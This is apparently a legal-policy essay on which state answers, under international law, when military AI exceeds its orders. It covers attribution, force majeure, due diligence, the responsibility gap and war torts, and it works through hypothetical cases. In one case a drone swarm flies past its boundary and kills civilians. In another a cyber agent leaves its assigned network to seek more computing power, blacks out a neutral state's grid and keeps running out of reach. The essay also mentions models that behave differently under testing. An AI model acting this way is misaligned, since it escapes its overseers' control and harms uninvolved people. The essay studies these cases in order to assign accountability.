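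Some military systems may threaten only one side. If the US Army lost control of an agent inside an enemy's air-gapped network, the agent would mostly damage the enemy, at least until someone carried a copy out. The Army might not regard that as a failure. The danger to the owner of such a system is small, so in the worked game the owner has little reason to wait. An analyst should therefore estimate *L* separately for each state and each type of system, and should be suspicious of any study that assumes a single figure for "military AI".

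## Assigning responsibility when the system exceeds its orders

When one state's software runs out of control and damages another state, the damaged state may have to respond within hours, but lawyers can take years to decide whose act it was. How responsibility is assigned also matters before any damage occurs, because a government that expects to be held liable for whatever its AI does has a reason to keep control of it. A legal analysis in Alternatives Humanitaires (2026) examines which state is accountable when an AI weapon kills civilians, for what, and to whom. Two hypothetical cases show how hard each of these questions can be to answer.

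In one scenario, state A is at war with state B, and its army releases forty drones to destroy armoured vehicles inside a ten-kilometre square of B's territory. The drones are ordered to return if they find none. They find none but fly on, cross a corner of neutral state C, and destroy a column of farm lorries back on B's side of the border, killing eleven people.

In the other case, A's cyber command puts an AI agent into B's air-defence network with orders to stay there. The agent leaves through a maintenance link in search of more computing power and gets into the software that controls the power grid of state D, which has no part in the war. A region of D loses electricity for nine hours, and A's commanders find out from the news.

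### Whose act was it?

Lawyers would begin with the articles on state responsibility by the International Law Commission (2001), a United Nations body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat most of them as binding custom. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Investigators first have to establish that the drones and the agent came from A. Attribution is the separate legal question of whether what they did counts as an act of A.

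Four of the articles could apply:

- Article 4 covers a state's organs, such as its army, ministries and courts.
- Article 5 covers outside bodies to which a state's law gives governmental authority. A company that A licensed to run cyber operations might be one.
- Article 8 covers people acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The bar is high. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States did not answer for everything the contras did, although these Nicaraguan rebels depended on its support.
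- Under Article 7, what an organ or authorised body does in its official capacity is still the state's act, even if it "exceeds its authority or contravenes instructions".

Article 7 matters most here, because A's defence in both cases will be that the system disobeyed. If that defence worked, a government could issue strict orders, tolerate breaches of them and avoid responsibility. The United Nations' *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2012) gives the standard example. Two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a Frenchman named Caire, failed, took him to their barracks and shot him. A claims commission held Mexico responsible because the officers had acted under cover of their status and used means that came with it. By contrast, when an Iran Air employee demanded extra money for a seat that a passenger had already confirmed, a tribunal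 treated the demand as a private act not attributable to Iran. The European Court of Human Rights has stated the general principle that a state's authorities "cannot shelter behind their inability" to make subordinates obey.

The officers who shot Caire wanted money, and the Commission's commentary says that improper motives make no difference if an official appears to be acting officially. By the same reasoning, A would gain nothing by proving that its agent was pursuing its own goal. The exception for private acts also seems not to apply, since a drone never acts in a private capacity.

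However, Article 7 covers organs, persons and entities, and lawyers have generally taken these to mean people or groups of people. The soldiers who launched the swarm stayed within their orders. Only the machines exceeded those orders, and the article doesn't mention machines.

### Weapon, state agent or legal person

Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, thinks Article 4 is enough to attribute the attack to the state. The armed forces are an organ of the state, so an attack they launch is the state's, whatever weapon they use and whatever goes wrong with it.

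In *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, Boutin argues that a person's conduct must have contributed to the breach. If an operator really controls the system, that person is the operator. If the system runs by itself once activated, or its operator approves every recommendation without time to judge them, that person is whoever decided to deploy the system and set its limits. Boutin finds the state responsible in all these situations. But if future systems evolve beyond human control, she thinks their link to any human might be too weak. A state might then have to answer for the system itself, as something acting under the state's direction or control (Article 8), though Boutin worries that this would encourage people to treat machines as legal subjects.

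Gaeta replies that if the decision to deploy is enough in the earlier situations, it should be enough in the last one. More fundamentally, she argues that attribution requires no causal link. Roberto Ago, whose reports shaped the articles, described attribution as a legal operation unrelated to natural causality. It is enough that people were performing a function of the state. This seems the better reading of the articles, and it stops A from escaping responsibility by arguing that nobody can explain what its software did.

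Article 8 would also be a poor fit for a disobedient machine. Gaeta points out that Article 7 doesn't extend to people who come under Article 8. The Commission adds in its commentary that a state that gives lawful instructions to people who are not its organs does not generally assume the risk that they will carry them out unlawfully. If the cyber agent came under Article 8, A's best defence would be that it had ordered the agent to stay in B's network.

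In *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, Pacholska (2022) agrees with Gaeta that, for today's weapons, the commander's decision to use them already makes the state responsible. She proposes treating fully autonomous weapons as agents of the state, akin to organs. By fully autonomous weapons she means systems that can change their own rules of operation beyond a set framework. In 1949 the International Court of Justice defined an agent of the United Nations as "any person through whom it acts", and she sees no reason why the idea could not include objects. Article 7 could then apply to the machine directly, and the state would be responsible without anyone having to show that a commander who used a properly tested weapon had done wrong.

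Pacholska says that this is a proposal, not current law. She reports that many military experts think such weapons are pure fantasy. An AI agent that writes its own code inside a network nobody can reach is already closer to her definition than those experts expected.

The South Korean legal scholar Jaemin Lee thinks nobody can say when a state is responsible for an AI until lawyers agree on what kind of thing an AI is. If systems became so independent of human control that they seemed to need legal personality, it would be hard to blame an owner who neither knew about nor controlled what they did.

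In Verfassungsblog's *Who Let the Bots Out* (2024), Rohit Gupta replies that the existing rules are adequate. He agrees with Gaeta that Boutin was wrong to rely on causation. But he thinks Article 7 covers only the humans who approve or use a system, and that Pacholska has yet to find a basis in existing law for treating a machine as a state agent. Where harm cannot be directly attributed to a state, he would hold the state responsible for failing to prevent it. He concedes that a system moving freely through cyberspace might one day have no clear tie to any state, but says this has not happened yet.

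The swarm's attack is attributable to A on nearly all these views, because A's army launched the attack, even though it went further than it should have. The cyber agent is a harder case, mainly because it could still be running after the war. Suppose a copy is active eight months later on rented servers in a fourth country. A's lawyers might turn to Article 10, which deals with rebels. A state doesn't normally answer for an organised rebel movement, because it can't exert effective control over one. The comparison is weak, since rebels are people who chose to rebel, whereas A built and released the agent. But without a ruling on such a case, an analyst should treat the question as open.

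Gaeta calls autonomous weapons "tools" of their users, even when the weapons are unpredictable. She is describing their legal status, so her view is compatible with dropping the tool assumption. A court could treat the cyber agent as A's instrument while A's engineers treat it as a system that works around their safeguards.

### Which obligation did it break?

An act of the state is wrongful only if it breaches an obligation. The swarm's flight over C is the simplest example of a breach. McGill University's *The Curious Case of the Wayward Balloons* explains, in discussing a stray balloon, that each state has "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over its airspace. The rule contains nothing about intent, so any excuse A has must come from elsewhere in the law.

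The attack on the lorries is more complicated. The principle of distinction requires armed forces to attack only military targets, but lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake breaches it. Pacholska imagines an army base with an automatic defence system. Villagers fleeing an attack approach in the dark, carrying machetes for protection, and the system marks them as a threat. In one version, human sentries wrongly confirm the threat and the commander approves the shooting. Pacholska thinks the army has not broken the law if nobody could reasonably have done more to check. She cites the Eritrea–Ethiopia Claims Commission, which in 2005 looked for evidence that Eritrea had meant to target civilians or had otherwise acted unlawfully, and did not infer a breach from the damage alone. If the system instead fires without human confirmation, the army has failed to do everything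 feasible to verify the target and has broken the law.

Gaeta rejects the defence of honest mistake for many of these rules, including the ban on attacking civilians. In the swarm case, A would probably lose on Pacholska's view too, because nobody checked the lorries. If the drones had learned to destroy as many vehicles as possible, they may not even have mistaken the lorries for anything else.

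The argument would matter more if an AI only supplied the information. Pacholska leaves open whether false intelligence from an AI should count as a mistake of fact or a technical error. If American forces had boarded the Chinese ship because of the chatbot's report, lawyers would have faced a similar question.

Boutin's most useful argument is that a state can break the law by developing or buying a system, even if the system never harms anyone. Article 36 of Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires states to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Boutin would extend this check to some AI that is not itself a weapon. She also argues that a state must seek information from its suppliers, since wilful blindness is no excuse. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it reviews new weapons under its own policy. No rule specifies what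 kind of review is good enough for a model that recognises when it is being tested. A government that knew a model could do this and still relied on its test results would have trouble defending its review.

The blackout in D is the weakest part of the case against A. Britain has said it doesn't recognise a separate rule against violating sovereignty in cyberspace, while France has said it does. Intervening in another state's affairs is normally banned only if it is coercive, and nobody in A was trying to make D do anything. Whether a blackout counts as a use of force depends on its scale and effects. So even if everyone agreed that the agent's conduct was A's, D might struggle to name the rule A had broken.

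### Excuses

A's most likely excuse is force majeure, under Article 23. Albader (2023), in *Exploring the Applicability of Force Majeure for AI Mistakes in Armed Conflict*, goes through its conditions one by one. The state has to show all of the following:

- An irresistible force or an unforeseen event occurred.
- It was beyond the state's control.
- It made compliance materially impossible.
- It was not due to the state's own conduct, either alone or in combination with other factors.
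- The state had not assumed the risk.

Tribunals read these conditions strictly. After French agents sank the Greenpeace ship Rainbow Warrior in New Zealand in 1985, France agreed to keep two of them on a Pacific island for three years, but took one away early for medical treatment. The arbitrators rejected force majeure because it requires that compliance be absolutely impossible, not just difficult. They accepted a different excuse, distress, for the agent's initial removal.

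If lightning had destroyed the swarm's navigation equipment, A might have a case for force majeure. Pacholska notes that lawyers usually accept a simple mechanical malfunction as force majeure, whereas a state that overlooked a design fault may be responsible for a poor weapons review. Learning the wrong goal looks much more like a design fault. And after the network incidents of 2026, A would struggle to argue that an AI agent leaving its assigned network was unforeseeable.

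A clean test record would be A's best evidence. The Commission's commentary allows the excuse to a state that contributed to the problem unwittingly and in good faith, provided its conduct did not make the event any less unforeseen. A government could try this argument if it had tested the agent thoroughly and had no reason to think the agent would behave differently in tests than in use, but the argument would be much harder to make if the government had read the published research on evaluation awareness.

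D's lawyers would also look for signs that A had accepted the risk. In the American case, they would surely quote Hegseth's sentence about imperfect alignment. But under the commentary, a state must assume the risk unequivocally and towards those to whom it owes the obligation. Hegseth was addressing his own department, so his memo would be better evidence that the Pentagon had foreseen the problem than that the United States had assumed the risk.

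Under Article 24, distress excuses an act that was the only reasonable way to save lives. It is a common defence for ships that enter foreign waters with mechanical trouble. It would not cover the uncrewed patrol vessel with the steering fault, because there was nobody on board to save. The vessel's owner would have to argue force majeure, and then explain why the vessel had not returned when the fault appeared.

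Even a successful excuse might not save A any money. Article 27 leaves open the question of compensation for material loss.

### What the responsible state owes

A state that has committed a wrongful act must stop the act if it is continuing and, where appropriate, promise not to repeat it. It must also make full reparation for the injury. This can mean restoring what was there before (restitution), paying for the damage (compensation), or acknowledging the wrong and apologising (satisfaction). A would owe D the cost of repairing the grid and probably some of the losses from the blackout.

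Gaeta keeps causation out of attribution, but it matters at this stage. Suppose the blackout closed a factory in D, and a customer abroad then went bankrupt. A would argue this loss was too remote. It could also ask for a reduction if D had carelessly left its grid software open to anyone who found the link.

A may be unable to fulfil its duty to stop. If the agent has copied itself into machines that A can't reach, A can hand over the code, warn other governments and help them search, but it can't recall the agent. A's promise that it won't happen again would also mean little if A kept using the same model elsewhere.

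D may have no court to go to, because the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. States often pay compensation without admitting responsibility. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, after its crew mistook it for a warplane. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million but did not accept legal responsibility.

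### Due diligence as a fallback

If a court decided that the agent's conduct could not be attributed to A, D could still argue that A should have prevented it. A state must not knowingly let others use its territory to harm other states, and must take reasonable care that activities under its control don't cause damage abroad. Gupta applies these duties to rogue AI. The wrongful act would then be A's own failure to take care, so D would not have to show that the agent had acted for A.

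Due diligence is most useful when A's armed forces did not release the agent, for example, if a thief stole it or a company in A let it escape from a test. Due diligence could also apply to the fourth country if its government knew that a copy was running on servers there and did nothing.

Gupta acknowledges the weaknesses. The duty is to make a reasonable effort, so A could reply that it did its best with a system nobody fully understands. The rule on harm across borders has also mostly concerned physical consequences, such as pollution, and how far it applies in cyberspace is unsettled. A 2024 European convention on AI might have filled part of the gap, but it makes exceptions for national defence and national security.

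### The responsibility gap

A state can owe compensation even if no individual did anything blameworthy, but much of the debate about autonomous weapons is about individual responsibility. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines which learn from their surroundings would inevitably make mistakes that neither their makers nor their users could predict. He concluded that society would have to give up such machines or accept a "responsibility gap", meaning that sometimes nobody could fairly be held responsible.

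Robert Sparrow applied the argument in 2007 to weapons that choose their own targets. He held that war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths it causes, and he argued that the programmers, the commander and the machine all fail this test. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, in which case it would be unfair to blame them. It would also be unfair to blame the commander, who can't predict or control which targets the weapon chooses. Punishing the machine would be meaningless because it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

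Sparrow's argument is weakest on the commander's responsibility. A commander who knows that a weapon's behaviour is unpredictable, and sends it to a place full of civilians, has made a choice that others can judge. Sparrow thought it would be unfair to hold commanders responsible for what they can't control, but it seems less unfair to hold them responsible for deciding to take the risk.

Criminal law is more demanding, because most war crimes require a guilty mind. Gaeta argues that the physical part of the crime is easy to establish, since the person who launches an attack performs it whichever weapon they use. The problem is proving what that person intended. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, the accused must normally have meant the harm to happen or known that it would in the ordinary course of events, so knowing that it might happen is not enough. The tribunal for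 the former Yugoslavia accepted in 2003 that recklessness could be enough for attacks on civilians, when it convicted General Stanislav Galić over the siege of Sarajevo. Gaeta suggests that someone who keeps using a weapon after it has attacked the wrong targets might even have the required intent.

The separate doctrine of command responsibility makes a commander criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates when the commander knew, or should have known, about them. But the subordinates must have committed a crime, and a drone can't have the guilty mind that a crime requires. The doctrine therefore does not make commanders responsible for their AI agents in the way Nichols wants. Prosecutors would have to charge the commander directly, or rely on a state's own military law, which can punish neglect of duty without proof of a war crime.

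### Does a machine with its own objectives widen the gap?

When a weapon pursues its own objective, the commander seems even less responsible for the harm. The commander of the swarm gave a clear order with a clear boundary, and the drones followed neither. If nobody had reason to expect this, there is a real gap in responsibility, and it is wider than for a missile with a faulty fin, because the commander had taken the precaution that should have worked.

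But once commanders know that a type of system sometimes exceeds its limits, they can foresee the general danger even if they can't predict the particular act, much like an owner who knows their dog bites. Fielding the system without extra safeguards then starts to look reckless.

How reckless a commander is depends on the odds of a break-in. A commander who relied on the very low break-in rate in Anthropic's own test records might reasonably think the risk small. One who knew that the rate was about one in five in the British government's test, and still released a similar agent into a connected network, would be taking a serious risk. But knowing those odds falls well short of knowing that harm will follow in the ordinary course of events, so a prosecutor might be able to prove recklessness but probably not knowledge.

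The commander may never have seen the system's test results. An official might have waived a test, or a supplier might have withheld a result. When a machine has its own objectives, blame therefore often shifts up the chain to the people who approved it, but it does not disappear altogether. The remaining gap in responsibility is mostly in criminal law, and lawmakers could narrow it by making reckless deployment an offence.

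### War torts

The law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed in 2016 that states should also close the gap by paying compensation. A tort is a civil wrong, for which the wrongdoer pays compensation rather than going to prison. Under her scheme of "war torts", a state would be strictly liable for serious violations of the laws of war by its autonomous weapons, meaning it would pay even if nobody had intended the harm or been careless. In 2022 she extended the idea to civilian harm from other weapons.

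States have accepted something similar for spacecraft. Under a 1972 treaty, a state that launches a space object must pay for any damage the object does on the ground, even if no one was at fault. When a Soviet nuclear-powered satellite went out of control and scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million under this treaty and other rules, and the Soviet Union eventually paid C$3 million.

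Strict liability, which makes a state pay for damage even when it isn't at fault, can give it a reason to adopt safeguards that the law doesn't require. Suppose each cyber mission has a 2 per cent chance of doing $5 million of damage to outsiders, so the expected damage is $100,000. A safeguard that halves the risk costs $30,000 per mission and prevents $50,000 of expected damage. If the law doesn't require the safeguard, a state that pays only when it is at fault saves $30,000 by leaving it out, while a state that always pays saves $20,000 on average by including it. In the worked game about racing, each state counted only its own losses. A duty to pay for damage would make it count some of the other side's losses too.

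Boutin thinks states should debate strict liability for military AI, but points out that it would need new rules. A scheme limited to autonomous weapons might also push armies towards weapons with human operators, even where those killed more civilians. Crootof's wider version would avoid this, though states would probably resist it even more. Some states would also refuse to pay an enemy.

### The UN talks after their 2026 sessions

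New rules would most likely come from the group of government experts that has been discussing lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2017. It works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The group adopted eleven guiding principles in 2019, although Pacholska notes that it had not agreed on a definition of the weapons. In 2022 it affirmed the general rule that a state is responsible for its wrongful acts, including those involving these weapons, but it did not say how attribution works when the machine exceeds its orders.

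Since 2023 the group has been assigned to draft elements of a possible agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding. Its mandate gave it until 2026, with final sessions in March and around the start of September, before a November conference to review the whole convention. The group decides by consensus, so any government that prefers the existing law can hold up a stricter text. Support for a treaty is much wider outside the group. In November 2025 a UN General Assembly committee voted 156 to 5 for a resolution calling for progress, but the United States and Russia voted against it.

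As of early December 2026, no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force, so an analyst has to work with the general law. Even if the review conference agreed to negotiate one, a new protocol under the convention would take effect only six months after twenty states had accepted it, and would bind only the states that did. The talks concern only systems that select and attack targets, so an agreement might not cover an unarmed vessel that hides a fault, or the cyber agent.

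### Paying for harm and preventing it

Whether the cyber agent had a goal of its own makes little difference to D's claim. If the blackout was A's act and broke a rule, A must compensate D, just as it would for damage from a badly written virus. Treating the two cases alike makes sense, because a government that could escape liability by blaming its machine would have less reason to control it.

Engineers who have to prevent another blackout need to know why the agent got out. If a coding error let it out, they can correct the code and test it again. If it left to get more computing power for its task, it may look for another way out after they close the maintenance link. They might then have to cut the connection physically or give the mission to a less capable system.

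Compensation also comes too late to calm a crisis. The families of the passengers on the Iranian airliner waited eight years for a settlement, but D would have to decide before its power was restored whether A had attacked it.
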